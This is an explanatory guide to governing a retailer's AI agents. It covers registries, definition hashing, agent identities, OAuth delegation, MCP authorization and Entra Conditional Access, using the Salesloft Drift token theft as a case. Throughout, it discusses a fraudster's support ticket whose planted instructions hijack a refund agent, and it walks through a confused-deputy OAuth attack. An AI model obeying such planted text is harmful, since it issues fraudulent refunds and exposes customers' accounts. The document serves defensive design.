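Agents change often, and reviewing every change takes time. InfoQ's *AWS Launches Agent Registry in Preview to Govern AI Agent Sprawl* reports on tests by Shinya Tahara, a solutions architect, who found that any update to a record reset it to draft, so the team had to submit it for approval again. If the retailer's 150 known agents each change twice a month and each review takes half an hour, that is 150 hours of reviews a month, nearly a full-time job.

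The released version of AWS's registry still creates a new draft when someone edits an approved record, but the last approved description stays in search until a curator approves the new one. Other teams may therefore read the old description while the updated agent is already running.

Microsoft's process avoids this mismatch. According to the company's documentation, users keep the previous version of the agent itself until an administrator approves an update. This keeps unreviewed updates from reaching them, but urgent fixes also have to wait for approval.

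The retailer can shorten the queue by matching the review to the change. A spelling correction in the description needs no approval. The team should rerun the planted-instruction tests after changing the agent's prompt, and repeat the whole process when the agent gets a new tool, model or source of private data.

These rules work only if the retailer learns about each change. AWS's automatic detection updates a record when certain settings change, such as the agent's protocol or web address. It doesn't copy the agent's prompt or model, so a developer could rewrite the prompt without changing the record. The version number also stays the same after AWS first detects the agent, unless someone edits it by hand.

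A hash can reveal such changes. It is a short string of characters computed from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same hash, and in practice even a one-character change gives a different one. The retailer can put the agent's prompt, model version, settings and tool schemas into one file, called the agent's definition, and store its hash in the registry. Kaptein and colleagues suggest that the policy engine recompute the hash at the start of every task and compare it with the stored one. If a developer raises the refund limit in the prompt from $100 to $1,000, the two hashes will differ. The engine can then refuse to start the task until someone replaces the old version and its hash in the registry with the new ones.

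A mismatch doesn't show what changed or whether it matters. Correcting a typo triggers the same alarm as raising the refund limit, so the retailer should keep the approved file and compare it with the current version line by line.

A matching hash shows that an agent's definition file hasn't changed, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will behave the same way. The payments team might change the code behind the refund tool without changing its schema, or a model provider might update a model without changing its name. A fraudster's ticket also leaves the hash unchanged, because it enters the conversation rather than the definition. Agents can also take different paths on the same task.

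The retailer has to run this check with separate software that reads the definition in use, because an agent that someone has tampered with could still report its old hash. A check run only at the start of a task will miss changes made during the task.

### Retiring agents and replacing owners

The retailer has to do more than change a registry record to retire an agent like the holiday refund agent that nobody switched off. According to Google Cloud, unregistering a component from its registry leaves the running software untouched. In AWS's registry, marking a record as deprecated hides it from search and stops automatic updates to the record, but the agent can keep issuing refunds.

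The retailer should first revoke the agent's credentials to cut off its access at once, and then shut down the software. Next it should remove the agent's permissions from the payment and email systems. It should mark the agent's record as retired last. Staff need the record to see which tools and identity they have to deal with, so deleting it first would make the other steps harder.

The retailer should also keep records of retired agents. If a customer disputes a holiday refund in March, an investigator will want to know who owned the agent that handled it and what the agent was allowed to do. AWS removes an automatically detected record when someone deletes the agent or when its host account leaves the organisation. The retailer can export a copy of the record before then.

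Agents often remain in use after the people who created them leave the company. Microsoft offers a rule that passes an ownerless agent to its creator's manager, but only for agents built with its Agent Builder product. The manager may not know what the agent does. The retailer should therefore review the agent again at each handover, and suspend a high-risk agent if nobody accepts ownership within, say, two weeks. It can learn of departures by adding a registry check to HR's offboarding checklist.

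### Deciding whether approval controls access

The biggest design choice is whether the registry only describes agents or whether an agent needs approval before it can reach tools and data. Three large vendors have made different choices.

| Product | What the registry controls | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Agent Registry | Which agents and tools people can find | An unapproved agent can still run and call tools |
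| Microsoft Agent 365 | Which users can install an agent, and which agents administrators block | Entra manages identities and access separately |
| Google Cloud's registry and gateway | Which destinations the gateway recognises by name | A policy can allow unregistered destinations |

AWS's registry is mainly a catalogue. In Caylent's words, it "only handles discovery, not invocation", so a company has to control access to the agents and tools by other means. AWS plans to connect approval to what agents can do while they run. On its open-source blog, AWS also describes a registry with a gateway that can block tool calls from unauthorized users.

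Microsoft used to show agents in several places. *Simplifying agent management with Agent 365* (2026) announced that Microsoft would retire Entra's registry pages from May 1, 2026, and make Agent 365 the single catalogue. Agent 365 can also import agents from AWS and Google Cloud, a feature that was in preview in May. Entra still manages agents' identities and the access rules attached to them. A company should therefore compare the Agent 365 catalogue with its list of Entra agent identities, because an agent may appear in the catalogue without having an Entra identity, and those access rules would then not apply to it.

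Google ties its registry most directly to access control. According to Google Cloud, the gateway looks up a request's destination in the registry and applies the company's access policies before forwarding the request. But the troubleshooting guide describes registration as "recommended", and a policy can allow an agent to reach unregistered addresses.

Registration with Google also doesn't mean the company has approved an agent, because Google adds some agents automatically. The company decides what to permit in its access policy. A registry-wide policy lets an agent reach everything in the registry, so anyone who can add an entry can expand what that agent can reach. The retailer can avoid this by writing policies that name individual tools.

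Making access depend on approval gives teams a reason to register their agents. If the registry is only a catalogue, the homeware buyer gains little from filling in a form, because the agent works just as well unregistered. If the supplier database accepts only approved agents, the buyer has to register the agent before it can use the database.

But mistakes in the registry can then stop legitimate work. Google's gateway matches web addresses exactly, so if the retailer registered only a tool's general address, the gateway will refuse requests to a regional one under policies that name individual tools. When Microsoft changed registries, its *Agent Registry API transition to Agent 365* warned that agents registered only through the old interface would stop working unless someone re-registered them before that interface was retired in June 2026. Slow approvals can also push teams to run agents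 under employees' logins instead, which makes the agents harder to find.

The retailer can require approval before an agent gets access to customer accounts or refunds, where mistakes are expensive, and just a catalogue entry for agents that use only public information. The approval rule works only if each agent with access to refunds has its own identity.

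## Giving agents identities and delegated authority

The customer-service agent can sign in to the retailer's systems with a shared service account (a login for programs rather than people), an employee's login or an identity of its own.

| How the agent signs in | Name in the payment log | How the retailer cuts the agent off |
|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | "support-tools", which five programs use | Change the password, which stops all five |
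| An employee's login | Tom Walsh | Change Tom's password, which locks Tom out too |
| Its own agent identity | customer-service-agent | Disable that identity and nothing else |

Suppose a $900 refund goes to a stranger. If it was sent from the shared account, an investigator has to work out which of five programs sent it. If the agent used Tom's login, the log lists Tom as the sender, though he may not have been involved. Tom's login also gives the agent all of his access, including the ability to approve his team's expense claims. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), written for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, recommends replacing this kind of impersonation with delegated authority, in which the agent acts for a user but other systems can still tell the two apart.

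A separate identity takes more work, because the retailer has to maintain credentials and permissions for each of its 150 known agents. The identity shows only which agent sent the refund. An investigator will also want to know whom the agent was working for, and that has to come from the access token.

### The Salesloft Drift token theft

Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites. It is owned by Salesloft, a sales software company. Many customers connected Drift to their records in Salesforce, a widely used customer database. They did this through OAuth, the standard framework for giving a program limited access without sharing a password. For each connection, Drift held an access token and a longer-lived refresh token, which is used to get new access tokens.

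Attackers got into Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, according to SecurityWeek. They later reached Drift's cloud environment and took its customers' tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, a Google report by Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), describes how they used the tokens to export records from many companies' Salesforce systems from August 8 to at least August 18. They then searched the records for passwords and for keys to other systems. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

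The attackers used Drift's tokens, so they did not have to trick the chat agent. Rapid7's *Safeguarding Salesforce* (2025) explains that Salesforce accepted the tokens, so the attackers needed no passwords and never faced a second login check. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on August 20, twelve days after the attackers' first known use of them. They could do this in one step because the tokens belonged to a named application. If Drift had used employees' logins, each customer would have had to find and reset them.

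Shorter-lived access tokens alone would not have stopped this theft, because the attackers also had the refresh tokens. Tokens that work only with a secret key might have stopped it, if Drift had stored the key separately from the tokens. It's hard to be more definite, since CyberScoop reported that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers obtained the tokens or why the cloud environment held them.

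The damage also spread beyond Salesforce. Larsen and colleagues found that the attackers had used other Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google accounts, and told customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised. A website chat agent probably doesn't need access to every support case from the past five years. A retailer that buys one should therefore record which of its systems the vendor holds tokens for and what each token can read.

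### How software proves its identity

Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) call fixed API keys an "antipattern" for agent identity, partly because they usually last a long time and are hard to replace. Their paper, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft recommends SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), which gives each program a unique name. The retailer's agent might be named `spiffe://shop.example/agents/customer-service`.

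The name is public, so the agent also needs a way to prove that the name is its own. It does this with a pair of keys. The private key stays with the agent, which uses it to sign messages, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signatures. A certificate is a signed document that links the public key to the agent's name. The agent gets one as follows:

1. The agent's software starts on a server and requests an identity.
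2. A separate component checks facts about the software that it can observe for itself, such as which server it runs on and which program file it came from.
3. If the facts match the retailer's rules, the component issues a certificate that is valid for, say, an hour.
4. The software gets a new certificate automatically before the old one expires.

No developer has to paste a secret into a configuration file, and a stolen certificate soon becomes useless.

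On an ordinary secure web connection, only the server presents a certificate. With mutual TLS (mTLS), both sides do, so the payment system can verify the agent before accepting a request. This verification covers only a single connection. If there is a gateway between the agent and the payment system, it ends the agent's connection and opens its own, so the payment system receives the gateway's certificate instead of the agent's.

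DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) ties the token to a key. The agent sends a public key when it requests a token, and the identity provider puts a fingerprint of that key in the token. The agent then adds to every request a short signed proof containing the request's address, the time and a number it never reuses. The payment system checks that the proof is fresh and that its key matches the fingerprint. A thief who copies only the token can't produce the proof. South notes that FAPI, a security profile for high-risk services such as bank transfers, requires tokens bound to a key through mTLS or DPoP.

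Neither method helps if an attacker controls the agent's server and can use the private key there. Like other identity checks, they don't stop the fraudster's ticket. But the retailer can keep planted text from extracting the credentials by never giving the language model access to them, as Kasselman and colleagues require. The surrounding application, or a gateway, adds the token after the model outputs its request.

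SPIFFE works best inside one organisation. As South points out, it depends on someone who controls the servers and can inspect what runs on them, and a courier company can't inspect the retailer's servers. A verified name also doesn't reveal which model or version the agent uses, so South suggests adding those details to the identity.

### Microsoft's blueprints

Microsoft creates agent identities from templates it calls blueprints. The retailer could make one blueprint for customer support and use it to create an identity for each support agent, all with the same security policies.

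According to Compass Security (2026), a security company that tested the system, the blueprint is a template that also holds the login credentials, while each agent identity holds permissions. To act as the customer-service agent, the software first signs in as the blueprint and receives an intermediate token, which identifies the agent and works only at Microsoft's token-exchange service. It then trades that token for one that a business system will accept.

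This leaves the retailer with fewer secrets to protect, but a stolen one can do more damage. If ten agents share a blueprint, someone who steals its credentials may be able to act as any of them. Permissions can also spread from a blueprint to its agents. When Vasilevitzky and Elkabas, of the security company Semperis, gave a blueprint permission to read all groups, that permission appeared in a token for an agent created from it. The retailer should give the refund agent its own blueprint, so that credentials leaked by the team that answers questions about opening hours can't be used to issue refunds.

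Resource systems can also identify the blueprint an agent came from. Microsoft advises logging the blueprint but not basing access decisions on it, because a rule that admits one agent would also admit every other agent from the same blueprint.

### Delegated access

An access token contains signed facts, called claims. The subject claim names the party the token is about, the audience claim names the system meant to accept it, and other claims list permissions and an expiry time. Microsoft's agent platform supports three patterns of access, and the subject is a different party in each.

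In delegated access, the agent acts for a signed-in user. Suppose Maria signs in to the retailer's website and opens a chat about her kettle.

1. The website obtains a token with Maria as the subject and the agent's blueprint as the audience, and passes it to the agent's software. The website has to do this because, as Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* explains, a blueprint can't start a sign-in itself.
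2. The agent's software sends the identity provider Maria's token, together with the intermediate token that identifies the agent.
3. The identity provider checks both and issues a new token for the accounts system.
4. The accounts system verifies the new token and opens Maria's account.

In simplified form, with names in place of long identifiers, the new token looks like this:

```json
{
  "sub": "Maria",
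  "azp": "customer-service-agent",
  "aud": "accounts-system",
  "scp": "account.read",
  "exp": "10:10"
}
```

The subject is Maria and the audience is the accounts system. The `azp` claim (authorised party) identifies the agent, and `scp` (scope) lets it read whatever Maria could read, which is her own account. (These are Microsoft's steps and claim names. A shop may keep its customers in another identity system, which would need a similar exchange.)

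This enforces one of the limits from the risk assessment, that the agent should open only the account of the customer it is dealing with. If the fraudster signs in, he becomes the subject, and no text in his message can change that. But the accounts system has to compare the subject with the account requested. If it checks only for `account.read`, the agent can still open another customer's account by sending that account number.

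The pattern doesn't cover everything the agent does. Maria can't issue herself a refund, so an agent with only her permissions can't either. A ticket that arrives by email overnight has no signed-in user behind it. If Tom asks the agent to handle the ticket, Tom is the subject, and he can open every customer's account.

Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about the acting party in these tokens. One page describes it as the blueprint, while the list of claims gives it as the agent identity. The delegated token that Vasilevitzky and Elkabas decoded contained the agent identity, which is also more useful to an investigator than the blueprint.

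### The agent acting as itself

For the refund, the agent can use its own authority. An administrator first grants the agent identity permission to create refunds. The software then signs in as the blueprint, gets the intermediate token and exchanges it for this one, with no user involved:

```json
{
  "sub": "customer-service-agent",
  "azp": "customer-service-agent",
  "aud": "payment-system",
  "roles": "refund.create",
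  "exp": "10:10"
}
```

The token's subject is now the agent, and its audience is the payment system. Microsoft lists the agent's permissions under `roles` and leaves the scope empty.

Nothing in this token relates to Maria. A hijacked agent could use it to refund any order, so separate rules have to enforce the $100 limit and check that the order matches the ticket. The log will show that the agent made the refund, but the retailer must also record the ticket number to know why.

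The retailer should also check what token lifetime its identity provider sets, because vendors can mean different things by "short-lived". Microsoft's sample token for this pattern is valid for 29,100 seconds, or just over eight hours, so a thief could use a token like it for a whole working day.

### An agent with its own user account

Some systems accept only users. The retailer's email system, for example, might send messages only from a mailbox that belongs to someone. In that case the retailer can create a user account for the agent and link it to the agent's identity:

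```json
{
  "sub": "support-agent@shop.example",
  "azp": "customer-service-agent",
  "aud": "email-system",
  "scp": "mail.send",
  "exp": "10:10"
}
```

The subject is the agent's user account, the audience is the email system, and the permission is to send mail. According to Microsoft, the account can't sign in by itself. The blueprint acts as the agent identity, which in turn acts as the user account. The agent gets only the delegated permissions granted to its identity.

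The main risk is that people and software will treat the agent's account as a human colleague's. Compass Security notes that agents' user accounts can belong to groups. If an administrator adds this one to "all staff", the agent may gain access to documents shared with that group, subject to its permissions. Microsoft's tokens contain a claim that marks the subject as an agent's user account, but an older system may ignore it. The retailer should use this pattern only where a system requires a user account.

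### Exchanging a token instead of passing it on

To handle Maria's chat, the agent uses one token for the accounts system, another for the payment system and a third for the email system. Each token should work only for its own system.

OAuth token exchange, published by the IETF as RFC 8693, is a standard way for a program to get a token for the next system it needs to reach. The program sends the identity provider a token it already holds and specifies the system and permissions it needs. The provider can refuse or issue a new token with a new audience and fewer permissions. Microsoft's on-behalf-of flow serves much the same purpose but uses a different format.

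Suppose the agent calls the order department's MCP server, which then has to contact the payment system to issue a refund. The quickest solution would be to forward the agent's token. If the payment system checks the token's audience, it will reject a token meant for the MCP server. If it doesn't check, the refund will go through, but the payment system will also accept tokens stolen from any other service with the same identity provider, such as the stock system or the staff canteen's ordering page, so an attacker could obtain refunds by stealing a token from the least protected of these services.

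Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* adds that forwarded tokens can bypass controls such as rate limits and can make a request appear in the logs to come from a program that didn't send it. Microsoft also enforces the audience rule at the start of delegated access. Its documentation page *Agent On Behalf Of Oauth Flow* (2026) states that the identity provider rejects a user token meant for Microsoft Graph, the interface to a company's mail and files, when an agent presents it instead of one meant for the blueprint.

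Exchange has a price. Each new system means another request to the identity provider, and the agent stops working when the provider does.

### How MCP handles authorization

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the part of the July 2026 specification that covers access, applies these ideas to tools. When an agent's software, acting for a user, contacts a protected MCP server for the first time, the process runs as follows:

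1. The software sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and returns the address of a file about itself.
2. The software reads the file to find out which authorization server issues tokens for this MCP server.
3. It identifies itself to the authorization server, either through an earlier registration or by giving a web address where its description is available.
4. It opens a browser window, where the user signs in and approves the access. The request includes a `resource` parameter, which is the address of the MCP server that the token is for.
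5. The authorization server returns a one-time code. The software checks the code's origin, if the response gives one, and exchanges the code for an access token. A secret created in step 4 prevents anyone who intercepts the code from using it.
6. The software calls the MCP server with the token, and the server checks that it is the intended audience.

If the token lacks a permission, the server should reply with the permissions required, and the software can request a new token. The specification recommends that the new request include the permissions from earlier requests. This avoids repeated approvals, but it works against least privilege on long tasks, because an agent that needed refund access once may still have it for the rest of the job.

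Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids an MCP server from forwarding the token it receives. To call the payment system, the server needs a separate token from the authorization server for payments. The specification doesn't define how the two authorizations relate, so each developer has to link Maria's approval at the MCP server to the resulting actions in the payment system.

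MCP has other gaps. Authorization is optional, and programs that run MCP servers on the same machine get credentials from local settings instead. Software must always send the `resource` parameter, but not every authorization server supports it. MCP also doesn't tie tokens to a key, so a retailer that wants DPoP has to add it.

The July revision changed fairly little. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six refinements, including the check on the code's origin in step 5, and finds no fundamentally new concepts. Companies that already run OAuth can therefore reuse much of what they have.

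### The confused deputy

The fraudster's ticket makes the customer-service agent a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. An MCP server can also become a confused deputy, even if every language model involved works as intended. Suppose the retailer runs an MCP server that connects agents to a courier's delivery system. The courier identifies the server by a single fixed ID, whichever agent is using it.

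1. Tom approves the connection once, and the courier's sign-in page stores a cookie in his browser so that it needn't ask again.
2. An attacker registers his own software with the MCP server and gives his own website as the return address.
3. He sends Tom a link that starts a new authorization request. Tom clicks it.
4. The courier's page finds the cookie, skips the approval screen and sends a code to the MCP server.
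5. The MCP server sends a code of its own to the attacker's website, and the attacker exchanges it for a token. He can now use the delivery system as Tom.

Tom approved the MCP server, and the attacker's software inherited that approval. The Model Context Protocol requires such servers to show their own consent page for each new piece of software, with its name and return address, before sending the user to the courier. Tom might still click "allow", but he would have a chance to notice an unfamiliar name.

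Delegated access reduces the problem for agents, since an agent acting for the fraudster has only the fraudster's permissions. This protection works only if the user also wrote the text the agent reads. When Tom asks the agent to summarise a ticket in which the fraudster has planted instructions, the agent acts with Tom's authority. Its token is valid and still lets it open other customers' accounts. The retailer could narrow this gap by requesting a token for only the ticket's account, if its accounts system supports permissions that specific.

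### From one agent to the next

Suppose Maria's chat agent passes her claim to a damage-claims agent, which needs to see her photograph of the kettle. Maria can read her account, change her address, and view or delete her photos. The customer-service agent needs permission only to read the account and view photos, and the damage-claims agent only to view photos. If P₀, P₁ and P₂ are the permissions of Maria and the two agents, each set should fit inside the one before it:

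P₀ ⊇ P₁ ⊇ P₂.

Security engineers call this attenuation. With token exchange, the damage-claims agent might end up with this token for the photo store:

```json
{
  "sub": "Maria",
  "act": {
    "sub": "damage-claims-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "customer-service-agent" }
  },
  "aud": "photo-store",
  "scope": "photo.read"
}
```

The outer `act` claim identifies the agent that is acting now, and the inner one identifies the agent that delegated the work. But the photo store can't use the whole chain to decide whether to allow access. WorkOS's *AI agents and the multi-hop delegation problem* reports that RFC 8693 treats earlier actors as information only and requires systems to consider just the current actor and the token's top-level claims.

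The chain also leaves out what each agent was allowed to do. Liu, Zhu and colleagues point out in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (2026) that the photo store sees the final scope but can't tell whether an agent along the way narrowed or widened it. The authorization server alone writes the list of actors, so the token holds no independent evidence that the customer-service agent agreed to the handover. OAuth's existing mechanisms also don't define a way to pause and ask Maria.

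*AI Identity* (2026) concludes that OAuth handles a single delegation well, but that by the third or fourth delegation no protocol can prove which person authorised which action. It warns that without such proof, systems with several agents will remain "fundamentally unaccountable". That goes too far for agents inside one company, because the retailer's own identity provider can issue every token in the chain, refuse any request for wider permissions and log each exchange. The warning applies better when the chain includes the courier's agent, because neither company can see the other's records.

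### Ways to carry the chain

**Central exchange.** In the arrangement just described, each agent goes back to the identity provider for a narrower token before it delegates. The retailer can cut off the chain by refusing further exchanges, but tokens already issued keep working until they expire, which takes up to ten minutes if that is their lifetime. The drawback, as WorkOS notes, is that the provider has to take part in every handover.

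**Narrowing without a server.** Macaroons, a type of token, let an agent add restrictions by itself. They use an HMAC, a function that turns a key and a piece of text into a short code, and which nobody can reverse in practice. The photo store starts with a secret key K:

s₀ = HMAC(K, token number)
s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "view only")
s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "Maria's order only")

The customer-service agent holds s₁. It adds the restriction "Maria's order only", computes s₂, and gives the damage-claims agent s₂ and the list of restrictions. The damage-claims agent can add another restriction in the same way, but it can't remove "Maria's order only" because that would require s₁, which it can't compute from s₂. The photo store recomputes the codes from K and checks that the last one matches the code it received.

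This guarantees that permissions never grow, but not that they were right to begin with. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a system called CAPMAS that combines such tokens with a step that selects permissions based on a task's meaning. A language model may make that selection. If it selects "all photos" for Maria's claim, the permissions are too broad from the start, and the HMAC only prevents them from growing further.

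Revocation is also harder because no server has a record of which narrower copies exist, so the retailer can't revoke them one by one. South calls revocation largely unsolved for such chains and suggests credentials that work only a fixed number of times. A token that allows only three photo views limits the damage, though the photo store then has to count them.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes three linked tokens. An ID token describes the user, and an agent-ID token describes the agent. The user signs the delegation token, which refers to the other two and sets limits and an expiry time. Maria's signature would give the photo store evidence that doesn't depend on the retailer's word.

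South and colleagues want those limits written as exact lists of resources, because a language model can misread an instruction like "don't share anything private". They suggest that a model translate the user's plain instruction into such a list for the user to approve, but they leave testing that translation to later work. Maria would also need a signing key and some patience, which is a lot to expect for a problem as small as a broken kettle.

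**A record of every handover.** Liu and colleagues propose adding a `delegation_chain` claim to the token, with one entry for each handover. Each entry contains the two agents, the permissions passed on, the authorization server's signature and, optionally, the delegating agent's signature. No entry can grant wider permissions than the one before it, and the server can pause to get the user's approval. The draft covers only linear chains, so it would not handle two agents that both pass parts of Maria's claim to a third.

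Another IETF draft instead uses transaction tokens for agents. A token service issues a replacement token at each handover. It updates a separate claim with information about the chain but keeps the original user and actor fixed, so that no agent along the way can swap Maria for another customer unnoticed.

### Which parts are standards

The IETF draft *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026) counts several dozen IETF drafts on agent identity or delegation. Anyone can submit a draft, and it expires after six months unless someone updates or replaces it. The paper also reports that in June 2026 the IETF's OAuth working group formally took up the topic of agents that act for users.

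| Status in late 2026 | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Published IETF standards | mTLS, DPoP, and token exchange with its `act` claim |
| Published specifications from other bodies | SPIFFE and MCP authorization |
| IETF working-group drafts | OAuth 2.1 and the framework from Kasselman and colleagues |
| Individual drafts | The delegation chain from Liu and colleagues, and transaction tokens for agents |
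| One vendor's design | Microsoft's blueprints and agent user accounts |
| Research proposal | The delegation token from South and colleagues |

These groups overlap. Parts of MCP's published specification build on OAuth 2.1, which could still change. The draft from Kasselman and colleagues advanced in September 2026, when a working-group version replaced it. The group has agreed to work on the text but has not approved it. The draft from Liu and colleagues will expire on December 8, 2026, unless they renew it.

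The retailer can build what its own agents need from the published standards. It may not have to delegate any of Maria's authority to the courier. The customer-service agent can send the claim with the photograph attached and wait for a decision, so the courier's agent needs no token for the retailer's systems. But the courier keeps a copy of the photograph, which the retailer can't revoke.

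## Enforcing policy when access tokens are issued

Whenever the customer-service agent needs a new access token, the identity provider can refuse to issue one. The retailer can therefore use a single rule to keep an agent out of many systems without changing those systems. Companies already use Conditional Access, a policy engine in Microsoft Entra, to decide when employees may sign in, and they can now use it to write such rules for agents.

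### From an agent's attributes to a token

Entra evaluates these policies whenever it issues or refreshes an access token, according to Microsoft. Farooque (2026), in *Conditional Access for Agent Identities in Microsoft Entra*, breaks an agent's request into four steps:

1. Entra identifies the agent.
2. It finds the policies that cover that agent.
3. It checks any condition those policies place on the agent's risk level.
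4. It issues the token or refuses.

Suppose the retailer wants to keep its ledger and payroll away from every agent that the finance team hasn't approved. An administrator first labels the agents and the systems, using what Microsoft calls custom security attributes. The agent that prepares the monthly accounts gets the approval status `Finance_Approved`, and the ledger gets the department `Finance`. The administrator then writes two rules, simplified here from samples in Microsoft's *Conditional Access (CA)* (2026), a set of notes for a research prototype:

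```text
Rule 1: finance data
  Agents:     all, except AgentApprovalStatus = Finance_Approved
  Resources:  Department = Finance
  Action:     block

Rule 2: agents that may be compromised
  Agents:     all
  Resources:  all
  Condition:  agent risk = high
  Action:     block
```

| Agent | Approved for finance | Risk | Token requested for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly accounts | Yes | Low | Ledger | Issued |
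| Monthly accounts | Yes | High | Ledger | Refused under rule 2 |
| Customer service | No | Low | Ledger | Refused under rule 1 |
| Customer service | No | Low | Payment system | Issued |

A missing label has opposite effects on agents and systems. Rule 1 blocks a new agent with no label, because only approved agents are exempt. But if someone sets up a payroll database and forgets to label it, the rule doesn't cover the database. Microsoft warns that Entra allows every token request from an agent when no policy applies, which is the reverse of default deny. A wrong label can also stop legitimate work. Someone might reasonably label the payment system `Finance` because it handles money, but then the customer-service agent could no longer issue refunds.

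Anyone who can assign the `Finance_Approved` label can give an agent access to the ledger, so the retailer should let only the people who approve registry entries change that label.

The prototype notes list a known weakness, which is that any software identity can request a token for any resource, even one where it has no role. A ledger that checked only the token's audience would therefore accept a token from an identity with no permission to use the ledger. Rule 1 makes that mistake less dangerous, because unapproved agents acting as themselves never get a token for the ledger.

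Microsoft recommends starting a blocking rule in report-only mode, in which Entra logs what the rule would have blocked but still issues the tokens. Someone then has to remember to switch the rule to enforcement. Rules for agents require an Agent 365 licence, which Microsoft sells separately or as part of a larger package, and rules based on risk need a higher tier of Entra.

### What the risk score can detect

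Rule 2 depends on a risk level that Entra's ID Protection service assigns to each agent. The level can rise when an agent requests resources it doesn't normally use, signs in unusually often, repeatedly fails to get access, or acts for a user whose account looks compromised. An administrator can also mark an agent as compromised, which sets its risk to high.

Unless a policy uses the score, Entra keeps issuing tokens to an agent even after recording it as high-risk. Microsoft provides a ready-made policy that blocks high-risk agents, and the retailer should check that it is switched on.

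According to the prototype notes, Entra ran all its detections for agents offline in March 2026, after the event. An attacker's first tokens could therefore get through.

The fraudster's ticket might not raise the score. The hijacked agent issues refunds through the payment system it uses all day, and it can issue hundreds of them with one token, so neither the resource it uses nor its number of sign-ins looks unusual. The signals are better suited to detecting a thief who has copied an agent's credentials and is trying them on one system after another.

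A busy sales weekend, however, might make an agent that is working properly look suspicious. The policies in Microsoft's setup guide block an agent's own identity only at high risk, but block an agent's user account at medium risk as well. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also interrupts more legitimate work. The retailer can estimate the extra interruptions by running rule 2 in report-only mode throughout a sale.

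### Which policies apply to which tokens

The retailer's agent uses all three kinds of access from the previous section. It reads Maria's account with her permissions, issues refunds as itself and sends email from its own user account. Conditional Access applies policies to the token's subject, which is different for each kind of access.

| Access | Policy must target | Policy can require |
|---|---|---|
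| Delegated | The user | Extra verification or other conditions that a person can meet |
| Agent acting as itself | The agent identity or its blueprint | Nothing; it can only block |
| Agent's user account | That user account | A managed device or network, if the agent runs on one |

Rule 1 doesn't cover delegated access, where an agent acts on a user's behalf. Suppose Helen, the head of finance, asks the customer-service agent to summarise this month's supplier payments. The token's subject is Helen, so the rule doesn't apply and Entra can issue a token for the ledger. An agent that nobody approved for finance can then read finance data. This limit remains in Microsoft's newest documentation. Entra Diff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a log of changes to that documentation, records a clarification that selecting an agent identity doesn't cover delegated traffic.

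The limit is easy to overlook, even inside Microsoft. Microsoft's *Admin Governance Layer*, part of the same prototype's documentation, describes a bank that discovers a vendor's agent reading financial reports on behalf of users. The bank blocks it with a policy aimed at the agent's blueprint, but that policy wouldn't apply under the product's current rules.

The retailer has other ways to stop Helen's request. The delegated token names the agent as well as Helen, so the ledger can refuse the token. Microsoft's *Conditional Access for agent identities* explains that a policy can treat the agent's application as the resource, so the retailer can also stop finance staff from signing in to the customer-service agent. A policy that applies to Helen could require a second login check before anyone gets a ledger token in her name, but she would face the same check when she opened the ledger herself.

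**An agent acting as itself.** If an employee's sign-in looks suspicious, Entra can ask for a code from the employee's phone. An agent can't complete that step, so the only control is to block it. Microsoft's *Target agent identities in Conditional Access policies* gives the agent's risk level as the only condition a policy can use. In January 2026, Farooque listed the same limits for agents' user accounts. Microsoft has since added device and network requirements for those accounts, in preview. These suit an agent that operates a managed Windows desktop, but a device requirement would permanently block an agent that runs directly in the cloud, because it has no device to check.

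A policy written for one kind of access doesn't apply to the others. If the retailer uses a policy to block the customer-service agent's identity, the agent can't get new tokens for refunds, but it can still get them for email and for customers' accounts. Even a policy that covers "all users" leaves out agents' user accounts. In an emergency, the retailer can instead disable the agent identity in Entra, which should stop new tokens of all three kinds because they all depend on that identity.

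Conditional Access protects only resources that use Entra. If the retailer's outside payment provider accepts an API key, the agent can issue refunds without requesting an Entra token. To prevent this, the retailer could put the key inside an MCP server that accepts only Entra tokens, and make sure that no other copy of the key exists. VentureBeat's *AI agents need more than access control* (2026), an article sponsored by Cisco, warns that anyone who can create an API key can route an agent around a company's controls.

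### What a token decision can't see

Entra may issue a token for the payment system before the agent has read the ticket. Entra can check the agent, the resource, the labels and the risk score, but not which order the agent will refund or for how much. The same token therefore works for Maria's $45 refund and for a $900 refund to a stranger.

*Admin Governance Layer* overstates the problem in its example of a budget service, where it says a token can't separate reading a budget from approving one. A company could define a separate permission for approving, just as the prototype's sample rules use different permissions for reading a budget and submitting one. But the retailer can't define a permission in advance for every order and amount.

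The decision to issue an access token isn't based on the agent's earlier steps, so it can't stop the agent from looking up one customer's account and emailing the contents to another customer.

Conditional Access also can't detect planted text, because a hijacked agent still authenticates correctly. *Control 1.11*, a guide to governing Microsoft agents, states that Conditional Access doesn't inspect an agent's prompts, tool calls, plans or output.

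### How many calls an agent can make after a block

Suppose the retailer notices the fraud and blocks the agent, which still has a payment token with 50 minutes left. The agent is stuck in a loop and makes two calls a second. If nothing rechecks the token, the agent can make

50 × 60 × 2 = 6,000 calls

before the token expires. If every call were a refund at the $100 limit, that would be $600,000. (At its normal pace of roughly 8,000 calls a day, the agent would make about 280.)

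The delay exists because the payment system checks the token's signature and expiry time itself, without contacting Entra again. *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), a post on Insinuator, the blog of the security company ERNW, puts the delay at up to 90 minutes when an administrator disables a user's account. A ten-minute token would cap calls at 1,200. Microsoft tried shorter token lifetimes as a general solution but dropped them because they made services less reliable and still left some risk.

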